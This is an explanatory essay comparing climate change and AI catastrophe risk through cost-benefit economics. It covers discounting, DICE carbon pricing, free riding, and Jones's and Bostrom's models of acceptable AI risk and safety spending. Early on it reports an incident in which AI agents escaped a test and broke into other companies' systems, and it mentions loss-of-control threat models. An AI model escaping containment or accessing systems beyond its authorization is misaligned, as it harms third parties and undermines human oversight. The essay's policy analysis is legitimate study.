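# Climate change and AI risk compared: cost-benefit arguments for delay, and their limits

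## The two risks and the arithmetic used to compare them

Climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are human-made dangers that writers on public policy often compare. Nearly everyone would gain if either danger shrank, but few people, companies or governments want to pay to reduce it. Economists' standard way to judge whether such spending is worthwhile is cost-benefit analysis, in which they add up all of a policy's gains and losses in money and approve the policy if the gains are larger. People have used this arithmetic to argue for heavy spending on both dangers now, and also for waiting.

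Warming comes mainly from burning coal, oil and gas, which releases carbon dioxide, a gas that traps heat. Much of it stays in the air for centuries, so the temperature depends more on accumulated emissions than on any one year's output. *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026), from the UN weather agency WMO, puts the average surface temperature for January to September 2026 at about 1.47 °C above the 1850–1900 level. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) expects 2.8 °C by 2100 on current policies, according to its October summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Heat is already killing people, and a provisional estimate in Global Issues' *‘Exceptional’ extreme temperatures to continue into next year, UN reports* (2026) puts excess deaths in Europe last summer above 30,000. Most climate scholars expect further warming to cause grave harm, but not human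 extinction.

AI is the newer and more speculative problem. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, are trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divides the feared catastrophes into two broad kinds. In one, people use a very powerful system as a weapon, for instance by getting its help with a biological agent. In the other, people lose control of the system itself. A small loss of control happened in July 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks on their own) got out of a test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its agents had also broken into four outside companies, and Meta disclosed that its agents had broken into one (Futrelle, *Time Has Run Out for AI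 Risk Deniers*, 2026).

Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, blame the July episode on OpenAI, which had trained its models to persist, removed many safeguards and left them running for weeks with too little supervision. They seem right about who was at fault, but that is only partly reassuring because the same carelessness with a more capable model could do more damage. They call the odds of an AI apocalypse "minuscule", whereas Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", a figure that Axios repeats in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

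Hattiangadi and colleagues also rank the two risks in the opposite order and call climate change an existential risk. That term covers human extinction and any equally permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Civilization could collapse permanently while some people survive, so their view doesn't necessarily contradict that of the scholars who rule out extinction.

### Putting a price on a danger

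Economists treat both problems as external costs, which fall on people other than those who cause them. A power company that burns coal keeps the revenue from the electricity, while farmers on another continent suffer some of the resulting warming. A frontier AI developer keeps the income from a more capable model, but would bear only a small part of the damage if somebody used it to make a weapon. The estimated money value of the harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide is called the social cost of carbon, but no comparable agreed figure exists for one more step in AI capability.

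Mitigation means spending or restraint that lowers the chance or size of a harm before it happens. For both climate change and AI risk, it is largely a public good, meaning that its providers cannot exclude anyone from the benefit and one person's benefit does not reduce another's. If Denmark cuts its emissions, Peru benefits from the slower warming whether or not it paid.

To add up gains and losses in money, an analyst needs a money value for lives. Economists derive one from willingness to pay, the most that a person or society would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a risk. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of death and would each pay $100 to remove it. On average, one of them would die without the payment, so together they would pay $10 million to save one life. That sum is the value of a statistical life, and US policy has used a figure of about $10 million. The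 name is slightly misleading, because the sum reflects what people pay to remove small risks, not the value of any particular person or what someone would accept in return for certain death.

The result of a cost-benefit analysis depends heavily on whether officials use the figure at all. The Trump administration will stop counting lives saved when it analyses air pollution rules and will consider only the cost to businesses, according to The New Republic's *Authoritarianism Is Climate Policy*. Leaving out the lives in effect values them at zero, so the analysis of a rule that exists mainly to prevent deaths will show costs and almost no benefits.

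Cost-effectiveness analysis gets round the problem of pricing lives. The analyst picks one result, such as lives saved, and compares how much of it each option buys per dollar. Here is an invented case, in which a government can put up road barriers, install hospital sprinklers, or do both:

| | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life | Benefit at $10 million a life | Net gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
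| Road barriers | $20 million | 4 | $5 million | $40 million | +$20 million |
| Hospital sprinklers | $90 million | 6 | $15 million | $60 million | −$30 million |

The barriers are more cost-effective than the sprinklers, at $5 million per life saved against $15 million, but that ranking doesn't show whether the government should buy either one. A cost-benefit analyst would buy only the barriers. If the value of a statistical life were $20 million, the sprinklers would also be worth buying, with $120 million in benefits against $90 million in costs, though they would still rank below the barriers. Arguments for delay are mostly cost-benefit arguments because someone arguing for delay is claiming that a purchase is not worth its price today, and a ranking of purchases cannot show that. Cost-effectiveness comparisons also need a shared unit, and tenths of a degree avoided and AI accidents avoided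 have none until somebody converts both into lives or money.

Time enters through the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which an analyst marks down future gains and losses when comparing them with present ones. A harm worth D dollars that arrives in t years, at a discount rate of r, has a present value of

D/(1+r)^t

At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, $1 trillion of damage a century from now has a present value of about $52 billion, while the same damage ten years from now has a present value of about $744 billion. By this test, a government that could prevent the damage for certain by spending $100 billion today should refuse if the damage is a century off and accept if it is ten years off. Climate economists have disagreed for decades over which discount rate to use. If the harm may never happen, the analyst also multiplies by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of the nearer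 loss counts as about $74 billion. Analysts can draw on a long record of temperatures and damages to estimate these values for warming, but for an AI catastrophe the probability, the date and the damage are all guesses.

### Two explanations of collective inaction

Collective inaction is a group's failure to do much about a danger that all its members would be better off without. *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (Chatonsky, 2026) describes the neglect of AI risk as a moral choice that people are making "collectively, by inaction". Chatonsky, an investor in Australian AI companies, compares the hundreds of billions of dollars that go into climate mitigation with a handful of underfunded AI safety institutes and some voluntary commitments by companies. The contrast is striking, but it does not explain why spending on AI safety is low.

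People may judge that acting now costs more than it is worth. Or they may judge it well worth doing but free ride, which means enjoying the benefit while leaving others to pay for it.

Suppose a mitigation programme costs each of ten equal-sized countries $4 billion to adopt, and each adoption spares every one of the ten $1 billion of harm. If all ten adopt, each pays $4 billion and avoids $10 billion of harm. But a country deciding alone would pay $4 billion to avoid only $1 billion of harm to itself, so it waits and hopes the other nine will adopt. Now suppose each adoption spares every country only $300 million. If all ten adopted, each would pay $4 billion to avoid $3 billion of harm, so the group is better off doing nothing. No country adopts the programme in either case, so an observer can't tell from their inaction alone whether adoption would benefit the group.

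The remedies differ, though. Free riders need an agreement that binds all of them. More evidence about the danger will not change their behaviour much, because they already believe in it. Countries for which the programme costs too much would be worse off under such an agreement. They need a cheaper programme, or evidence that the harm is worse than they thought.

It is harder to tell why real governments fall short on emissions cuts. UNEP calculates that emissions must fall 45 percent below their 2025 level by 2035 to follow the lowest pathway it still considers possible, on which warming overshoots 1.5 °C and comes back down by 2100. The new national pledges add up to a cut of 11–15 percent, according to figures reprinted by Desdemona Despair. The shortfall looks like free riding, because most of these governments have signed the Paris Agreement, which commits them to holding warming well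 below 2 °C. But signing required little of them, and some may never have thought the full cut worth its cost.

In AI, an open letter of July 2026 fits the free-riding account better. More than 1,300 executives, researchers and engineers, at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, asked the US government to back an international effort to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI, according to The New York Times' *When AI goes rogue* (2026). The signatories presumably think a slowdown that also binds their rivals is worth having, and doubt that one company can deliver it alone. By contrast, *AI's Meet-Cute With Climate Denial* (Gearino, 2026) reports that President Trump has called concern over both warming and AI a "hoax". To someone who holds that view, the expected harm is close to zero and no precaution seems worthwhile, so free riding isn't needed to explain a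 refusal to act.

### How the comparison grew

In his book *Catastrophe* (2004), Richard Posner, then a US appeals court judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, applied cost-benefit reasoning to a range of possible disasters, including global warming and superintelligent machines.

Nine years later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies AI risk, looked to climate policy for hints about how governments would handle AGI. *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013), which reports the initial findings, says that the history of climate mitigation would probably teach the researchers little, because they thought the expected damage from warming was far smaller than that from AI.

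The comparison between climate change and AI risk reached a wider public in 2023. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told Reuters that AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change (Fortune, 2023). He said that the remedy for warming is obvious, which is to stop burning carbon, but that for AI "it's not at all clear what you should do." Others have since repeated this point.

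In October of that year Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told The Guardian that the world must take AI risk as seriously as climate change. He said the international response to warming had come too late and "we can't afford the same delay with AI." In the interview, which Slashdot excerpts in *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*, he proposed starting with a scientific panel like the one for climate, though he thought no existing model of regulation was "directly applicable".

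Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a blog essay from around the same time, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history, that decades of patient work are paying off. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as they do now, and cheap clean technology then made possible laws that voters would once have refused. For AI, the essay recommends building organizations and relationships early and expecting the work to take a long time. UNEP's latest findings partly support both readings. Solar and wind power exceeded even the most optimistic forecasts, but the world still lost its chance of staying below 1.5 °C.

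The legal scholars Wiener and Rowell took up the subject in their 2025 article *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk: Lessons from Climate Change Policy*.

On September 8, 2026, the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon's post, which says "No other human activity poses this level of danger" and so ranks AI above burning coal. The comparison spread within weeks. Chico Harlan's October article in The Star, *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026), presents both threats as frightening and human-caused, with AI now foremost in public discussion around the world.

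Much of the argument that autumn was about which risk was greater and which deserved more attention. The climate writer Bill McKibben, in *A human environmentalism* (2026), still considers the greenhouse effect by far the biggest threat to the world, yet thinks that even a modest chance of billions of deaths is reason enough to shut AI down. Prideaux (2026), in *THE CATASTROPHE WE PREFER TO IMAGINE*, objects that talk of an AI apocalypse distracts people from losses already happening, such as the August floods in Nepal. Hopkins (2026), in *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won’t*, complains that both camps argue about magnitude (D in the notation above) when the real difference is time (t).

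There are four main positions in this debate. Some argue that, for now, the costs and benefits favor delay. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophe, without relying on longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. Others, in the spirit of the economist Martin Weitzman's work on climate catastrophe, think governments should insure against the worst outcomes even when nobody can estimate their probability. Still others reject the comparison because they think climate change and AI differ too much for a cost-benefit calculation about one to guide decisions about the other.

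## The case for waiting

A person can believe that a danger is real and justifies costly action, and still think that most of that action should come later. For climate change, waiting means putting off deep cuts in emissions. For AI, it means putting off restrictions on developers while they continue to build the technology. Economists have developed the argument most fully for climate change. William Nordhaus of Yale, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, has been revising the same model since about 1990.

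### How DICE sets a carbon price

Nordhaus's DICE model (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy) treats the world as one economy that makes a single product. In each five-year period, people consume some of the output, invest some, and can spend some on cutting emissions. Emissions warm the planet, and the warming destroys part of later output. A computer searches for the mix of consumption, investment and emissions cuts that gives people the most well-being over the centuries, giving less weight to well-being that comes later.

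Two formulas do most of the work. For the latest version, Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, estimate that warming of 3 °C costs 3.1 percent of world output. Damage grows with the square of the temperature, so the share of output lost at T degrees is about

0.0035 × T²

The other formula gives the cost of cutting emissions by a fraction μ. In the preliminary version, Barrage and Nordhaus's *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2023), the share of output it takes in 2020 is about

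0.109 × μ^2.6

By this formula, removing the first tenth of emissions costs about 0.03 percent of output, and removing the last tenth costs about 2.6 percent, nearly a hundred times as much.

The best policy is to cut emissions until avoiding one more tonne would cost as much as the harm that tonne would do. The dollar value of that harm is called the social cost of carbon. Governments can achieve this with a carbon price. If companies must pay $50 for each tonne they emit, they will make every cut that costs less than $50 a tonne and pay the charge on the rest.

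The carbon price should rise over time because a tonne emitted later does more harm, valued at the time of emission. By then the world is hotter, the economy exposed to damage is larger, and the worst of the damage is closer. Along the best path in the 2024 version, the social cost of carbon is $50 a tonne in 2020, $59 in 2025 and $125 in 2050. Emissions cuts also deepen, from 5 percent in 2020 to 39 percent in 2050 and 84 percent in 2100.

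### Four reasons to start slowly

People can invest the money they don't spend on cutting emissions. At a return of 4.5 percent a year, the near-term figure in DICE, $1 billion grows to about $9 billion in fifty years. An emissions cut that costs $1 billion now and prevents $5 billion of damage in fifty years is therefore a worse buy than an ordinary investment. This assumes that someone actually invests the money and that the people harmed by warming get some of the proceeds.

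Future people will also probably be richer, and an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Economists combine this with plain impatience in a formula for the discount rate:

r = ρ + φg

Here ρ is the rate at which people discount well-being merely because it comes later, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and φ measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. In the preliminary version ρ was 1 percent and φ was 1.5, so growth of 2 percent a year gives a discount rate of 4 percent. The model accounts for both growing capital and richer descendants in this one rate, so an advocate of waiting shouldn't count them as two separate discounts.

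Cutting emissions also gets cheaper over time. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that eliminating net emissions would have cost 11 percent of world output in 2020 but will cost only 2.7 percent in 2100. This estimate is a weak argument for waiting because their model, DICE, assumes that costs fall on a preset schedule whether or not anyone buys clean technology. They concede that real innovation responds to prices and regulations. If so, some of the savings that make waiting attractive will not materialize if people wait.

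Finally, waiting allows time for knowledge to improve. The economist William Cline favoured aggressive cuts, but in *Modelling economically efficient abatement of greenhouse gases* even he proposed two phases, with "more moderate action in the first decade pending further scientific confirmation". DICE does not include this reason for waiting, because its planner knows everything from the start. Economists treat the benefit of waiting to learn separately, as option value.

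The model provides good evidence that haste can be ruinous. Holding warming to 1.5 °C would have required emissions to fall almost to zero within five years. Barrage and Nordhaus calculate that this would have meant either cutting emissions implausibly fast or a depression in which output fell by about 75 percent.

### Why the advice tightened

In *An Optimal Transition Path for Controlling Greenhouse Gases*, Nordhaus (1992) concluded that a modest carbon tax would be efficient, while rigid limits on emissions or temperature would impose large net costs. The tax in this first version of his model started at about $5 a ton, according to *Climate Change Policy*, a later study of uncertain climate damages. The model projected about 3.3 °C of warming by 2100 under the policies of the time, and such a small tax would have reduced that only slightly.

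The 2007 version of Nordhaus's DICE model recommended a tax of $42 per ton of carbon in 2015, rising to $217 in 2105, according to *Rolling the DICE* (Murphy 2008), an economist's critique of the case for carbon taxes. That equals about $11 and $59 per ton of carbon dioxide, the unit now in general use. By 2017 Nordhaus's figure was $31 per ton of carbon dioxide, according to the economics website Econlib. Warming under the recommended policy was still 3.5 °C in 2100, and the temperature would keep rising after that, as noted in a critique published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking.

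In the 2024 version, the recommended price reaches $115 in 2050 and warming in 2100 is 2.6 °C. Inflation accounts for less than half of the increase in price since 1992. When Barrage and Nordhaus reran the 1992 model in 2019 dollars, it gave a social cost of carbon of $18 a tonne under current policies, compared with $66 in the latest version.

The largest change is in the damage estimate, which has almost doubled since the 2016 version. New studies raised the basic estimate of losses at 3 °C of warming from 1.2 to 1.6 percent of output. Barrage and Nordhaus then added 1 percent of output for tipping points, where part of the climate system changes abruptly, and 0.5 percent for harms that the studies leave out. They also lowered the discount rate and corrected the carbon cycle, because oceans and forests absorb a smaller share of emissions as total emissions grow. Finally, they let the planner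 cut methane and other gases as well as industrial carbon dioxide, which makes tougher targets achievable.

Most of these are judgements about economics. In *Evolution of Assessments of the Economics of Global Warming*, Nordhaus (2017) reviewed 25 years of revisions to the DICE model and found that its environmental parts had changed much less than its estimates of output, damages and the social cost of carbon. The social cost of carbon in 2020 is $32 at a discount rate of 5 percent a year and $485 at 1 percent. Nordhaus's best-known opponent on discounting has been the British economist Nicholas Stern. Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues updated the climate science and damages in DICE, used a range of experts' views on what people owe later generations, and found that even the UN's targets may be optimal.

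So DICE is a good argument for starting gradually, but it no longer supports current policies. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that the average carbon price worldwide was about $6 in 2022, roughly a tenth of what the harm would justify. Compared with continuing current policies, their best policy is worth about $120 trillion in present value, and a stricter policy that keeps warming below 2 °C is worth $107 trillion. On these figures, the stricter policy gives up about a tenth of the possible gain, while continuing current policies gives up all of it. Both estimates are too favorable because they assume that every country takes part, but that applies to the strict policy as much as to the gradual one.

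### Copenhagen and the US Senate

A well-known decision from 2004 shows how cost arguments supported waiting in public debate. Bjørn Lomborg, then director of Denmark's Environmental Assessment Institute, asked a panel of eminent economists how to spend an extra $50 billion to improve the world. The panel considered 38 proposals and ranked 17. According to the organisers' announcement, Copenhagen Consensus (2004), it gave $27 billion to HIV/AIDS, $13 billion to malaria and $12 billion to malnutrition, slightly more than the budget. The Minneapolis Fed's *Copenhagen Consensus priority proposals* shows that the panel ranked the three climate proposals last: an "optimal" carbon tax, the Kyoto Protocol (the 1997 treaty that bound rich countries to cut emissions), and a higher tax meant to limit the risk of very large damage.

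The panel rated all three "bad", meaning that it thought their costs exceeded their benefits, according to a passage from The Economist quoted in *Copenhagen Consensus* (John Q, 2004). An optimal tax can't cost more than it is worth, so the verdict probably reflects a disagreement about the discount rate. Cline, who wrote the climate proposals, had discounted at 1.5 percent a year, and the panel preferred about 5 percent. At Cline's rate, $1 of damage a century away counts as 23 cents today, and at the panel's rate it counts as less than one cent. The panel's rejection of Cline's tax therefore doesn't show that it would have rejected a low starting price like Nordhaus's. The economist Jeffrey Sachs wrote in *Seeking a global solution* that the exercise's headline conclusions "do not withstand close scrutiny".

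The panel had a serious point about opportunity cost, which is what people give up by spending money on one thing rather than another. Money spent on malaria in 2004 saved people who would otherwise have died within a few years, while money spent on cutting emissions would mostly have helped people not yet born, many of whom will be richer than the malaria patients were.

Seven years earlier, the US Senate had set terms for any climate treaty. As Senator Robert Byrd submitted it, the Byrd-Hagel resolution opposed any agreement that would bind the United States to cut emissions without also binding developing countries in the same period, or that would do "serious harm" to the American economy (Congressional Record 1997). The measure was non-binding and had 65 sponsors, according to an article by the Republican politician Jack Kemp reprinted in the Congressional Record (1997). The Senate passed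 it 95–0. President Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol the next year but never sent it to the Senate for approval.

In the Byrd-Hagel resolution, senators demanded a detailed account of what a treaty would cost the economy but did not ask for an estimate of the damage it would prevent, so they asked for only half of a cost-benefit analysis. Their other condition, that developing countries also commit to limits, was sounder. Emissions from poorer countries were growing quickly, and some factories might have moved there to avoid limits elsewhere. But neither condition rests on any of the four reasons for starting slowly. A senator who thought deep cuts were urgent could still have opposed making them unless developing countries did too.

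### What slowing AI would cost

The cost of cutting emissions early is mostly lost economic output. Restricting AI early could also lead to deaths, because researchers hope that advanced systems will find cures that would otherwise come decades later or not at all. If a restriction delays those cures, some people will die of diseases that could have been cured.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has tried to weigh such gains against the risk of extinction. He told SIEPR, the university's economic policy institute, that AI could be more important than electricity or the internet and also more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he asks under what conditions society should continue with rapid AI progress or stop it.

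Suppose that AI raises the growth of consumption per person from 2 percent a year to 10 percent for good, but that there is a one-time probability δ that it kills everyone at the start. Let U₀ be the total well-being people can expect without AI, and U₁ what they can expect with it if they survive. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − δ) × U₁ is greater than U₀, so the largest acceptable risk is

δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁

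The answer depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility, written here as γ (the same quantity as φ in the discounting formula). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much.

The next table shows the model worked through with round numbers. In this example, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, people discount future well-being by 1 percent a year, and 1 percent of them die each year. Only people alive today count. In the last column, AI also halves the death rate.

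| Curvature (γ) | Largest acceptable risk, faster growth only | Largest acceptable risk, faster growth and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 59% |
| 2 | 5% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% |

If γ is 1, people should accept more than a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for 10 percent growth. If γ is 2, they should accept only a 5 percent chance, and even infinite growth would raise that only to 7 percent, because there is a limit to how much good consumption can do them. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk is above a quarter in every row, and γ matters much less, because people are risking their lives mainly to gain more life. Jones draws the same two lessons from the model.

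Jones also has a simpler version, in which the danger recurs for as long as people use AI (lecture summarised in Markus' Academy, 2023). Suppose each year of use brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent chance of extinction. With γ at 1, people should use AI for 40 years, become about 55 times as rich, and then stop, having run a total extinction risk of about one in three. They stop because rich people have more to lose by dying and less to gain from further growth. This result is sensitive to the yearly risk, and if that is 2 percent instead of 1, they should never start.

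These figures are tolerances, not estimates of the actual risk. They also come from a choice between AI now and no AI ever, whereas most supporters of a slowdown want AI later and safer. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* extends the model to allow for a pause. Its author reported in August 2025 that a coding error had invalidated the original results on pausing, and that with corrected code some pause is optimal for certain values.

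The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", by which he means ageing. He answers the slogan that if anyone builds it, everyone dies by saying that one "could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*).

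Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, and this makes high risks easy to justify. Suppose someone has 40 years left but could expect to live 1,400 years if superintelligence cured ageing. If they cared only about expected years of life, they should accept any chance of death up to 97 percent. Bostrom's fuller models discount the future and give extra years less value, but even then a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best timeline further.

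Even so, Bostrom favors a pause in many of the cases he models. Developers would move quickly until the system is capable, then pause briefly before putting it fully to use, a plan he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Roughly 0.7 percent of the world's population dies each year. If all that matters is how many people now alive survive to benefit, a year's delay is worth it only if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by at least about 0.7 percentage points. Safety researchers might achieve that in a year with the finished system to study, but they are less likely to while still guessing at its design, so the pause might belong at the end.

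The conclusion depends on leaving later generations out. If their lives count too, losing all of them is so much worse than a few years' delay that even a small reduction in risk could justify a long wait. Bostrom posted the paper online as *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with a warning that he had set this perspective aside and that anyone judging the best timeline overall would have to consider it. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless calls the accelerationism he finds in the paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

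### Waiting for proof of harm

Most politicians who oppose early regulation of AI say that governments should wait for a definite harm and then regulate that. They do not argue from expected years of life. US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". A month later Glenn Youngkin, then governor of Virginia, vetoed a bill on high-risk AI, arguing in part that existing laws covered discrimination, privacy and libel.

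To write a good rule, officials need to know how a technology causes harm, and with a new technology they usually don't. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model for fear that people would misuse it, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. A law written that spring to restrict models of that size would have prevented very little harm, and it might still be in force. Early rules also tend to favor the large companies that can afford to comply with them. Courts can already make a company pay for damage it causes, which gives it some reason to take care before any regulation exists.

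The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the position a scholarly basis in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly even when technology advances quickly. If so, people will have time to see problems and correct them. They want governments to gather evidence and make society more resilient, and they oppose drastic limits on who may build AI. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic used similar logic when he proposed starting with laws that make companies disclose what they are doing and adding stricter ones if the evidence of danger grows.

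Waiting for harm before regulating works when the first harm is small enough to survive and clear enough to learn from. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents met both conditions, and it points to a specific remedy, tighter containment during testing. Someone who said in 2025 that governments should regulate once harm appeared ought now to support at least that remedy. But waiting for proof is a poor policy when the first harm could kill millions of people, because the proof would come too late to save them.

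### Waiting because of rivals

Other advocates of waiting may grant that AI is dangerous but say that one country cannot make it safer by holding back. In a May 2025 interview, Vance was asked about a pause. He wondered whether China would pause too, and feared that if it did not, Americans might end up subject to Chinese AI. Amodei argues more broadly in his January essay that if one company stopped, others would build the same systems almost as quickly, and that if every democracy stopped, authoritarian states would carry on.

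If that is right, a slowdown by one country gives up much of the benefit and removes little of the risk. It could increase the risk if a less careful developer then takes the lead. But this is an argument only against acting alone. The people who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI work in the same race, and they drew the opposite conclusion from it. Jones's model has no rivals, because a single planner decides for everybody. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma model*, a walk-through of the mathematics, calls the assumption that society can decide collectively "a big if".

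### Which climate reasons carry over to AI

People who favor waiting to act on AI rely mainly on the hope that knowledge will improve. The case for regulating only after harm has been demonstrated rests entirely on this hope, and Amodei's proposal to begin with disclosure also depends on it.

Arguments for waiting on AI rely partly on the idea that prevention gets cheaper. Bostrom proposes a late pause on the assumption that a year of safety work will achieve more once the system exists. Climate economists have estimated how far the cost of cutting emissions falls, from 11 percent of output to 2.7 percent, but nobody has a comparable estimate for making AI safe. That cost could well rise if more companies and countries become able to build dangerous systems.

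The argument that capital grows applies differently to AI than to climate change. In DICE, people who put off emissions cuts can invest in almost anything, and the returns can help their descendants cope with the damage. In Jones's model, AI is itself the investment, and it may kill the people it makes richer, leaving nobody to compensate.

The expectation that future people will be richer has opposite implications for climate change and AI risk. In DICE, it is a reason to let them bear more of the cost, because each dollar will mean less to them. Jones argues that people have more to lose by dying as they grow richer, so they should become more cautious.

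Two of the most common arguments for waiting on AI resemble climate arguments made outside DICE. The appeal to lives that AI could save is like the Copenhagen panel's preference for treating malaria first, and the appeal to China is like Byrd-Hagel. Nordhaus never recommended a carbon price of zero. Even the 1992 version of DICE began with a small tax and a plan to raise it. Of the proposals for AI, only Bostrom's and Amodei's include anything like that schedule.

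## The case that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already calls for large spending

Economists who want more spending on AI safety now can use the same cost-benefit methods as those who advise waiting. They start from the $10 million that US agencies use as the value of a statistical life. They don't have to believe that AI will probably kill everyone, or give any weight to people born centuries from now.

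Suppose that AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing that risk is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger lies within the next twenty years, spreading the payment over that period would take about 5 percent of GDP a year. Jones (2025) starts from this reasoning in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* and builds a model around it. In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma*, he asked whether society should accept the risks of AI. Here he assumes that companies will build it and asks how much people should spend to make it safer.

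The $100,000 is an upper limit, because people should pay that much only for something that removes the whole risk. Real precautions may remove a small part of it or none, and the model is mainly a way to account for that.

Jones wrote the paper at Stanford. He has since taken leave to be a paid employee of Anthropic from June 30, 2026, according to the author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones 2026), a Chinese translation of a later article.

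### Jones's rule for spending

In the model, one typical person decides once how to divide income between consumption and mitigation during the current period, which might last ten years. At the end of the period, either AI kills everyone or the danger passes for good. Spending more on mitigation leaves less to consume now but raises the chance of survival.

The person should keep adding to mitigation until the last dollar buys only a dollar's worth of extra safety. Jones rearranges this condition into a rule for s, the share of income that goes to mitigation:

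s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

The left side is the ratio of mitigation to consumption. On the right, η is the elasticity of risk to spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, δ is the risk of extinction, and v is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Americans consumed about $56,000 each in 2023, and $10 million is roughly 180 times that, so v is about 180.

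For a rough estimate, Jones picks values that he considers low. He supposes that the risk is 1 percent and that spending 1 percent more would lower it by a hundredth of a percent of itself, from 1 percent to 0.9999 percent. The right side is then

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

and s is also about 1.8 percent. Because the rule is a simple product, someone who thinks the risk is ten times smaller but mitigation ten times more effective should spend the same amount.

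### The full calculation

The rough estimate treats the three factors as fixed, but they change as spending rises. Early precautions leave less risk for later ones to remove, and people who have already given up a lot of consumption miss each further dollar more. For the full calculation, Jones assumes a one-time extinction risk of 1 percent, ten years from now. No amount of money can remove half of it. Spending equal to one year's GDP removes half of the other half, and each further year's GDP removes half of what is left of that. After spending n years' worth of GDP, the remaining risk is

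0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^n

One year's GDP therefore cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.

Jones also lowers the value of life, because a 40-year-old with 40 years left today will have only 30 left when the danger arrives. Together with a discount of 1 percent a year, this reduces the value from 180 years of consumption to about 120. The calculation gives no weight to later generations.

With these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. For the United States that is nearly $5 trillion a year. It would remove two-thirds of the removable risk and leave a 0.67 percent chance of extinction. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

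| Case | Best spending (% of GDP a year) | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
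| Life worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Better mitigation technology can lower the optimal budget. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80 percent of the removable risk instead of 50 percent, optimal spending falls from 15.8 to 12.5 percent of GDP, because removing most of that risk takes less money.

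Nobody knows the true values, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share of that risk from 0 to 100 percent, and the value of life from $5 million to $15 million. The share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate ranged from 0 to 99 percent, and the time until the danger arrives from 5 to 20 years. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent. When Jones let the initial risk go as high as 10 percent, average spending rose to 20.7 percent of GDP and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 12.8 percent.

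These percentages describe the ranges that Jones chose. They don't mean there is a 65 percent chance that spending 1 percent of GDP is wise.

### When the best amount is zero

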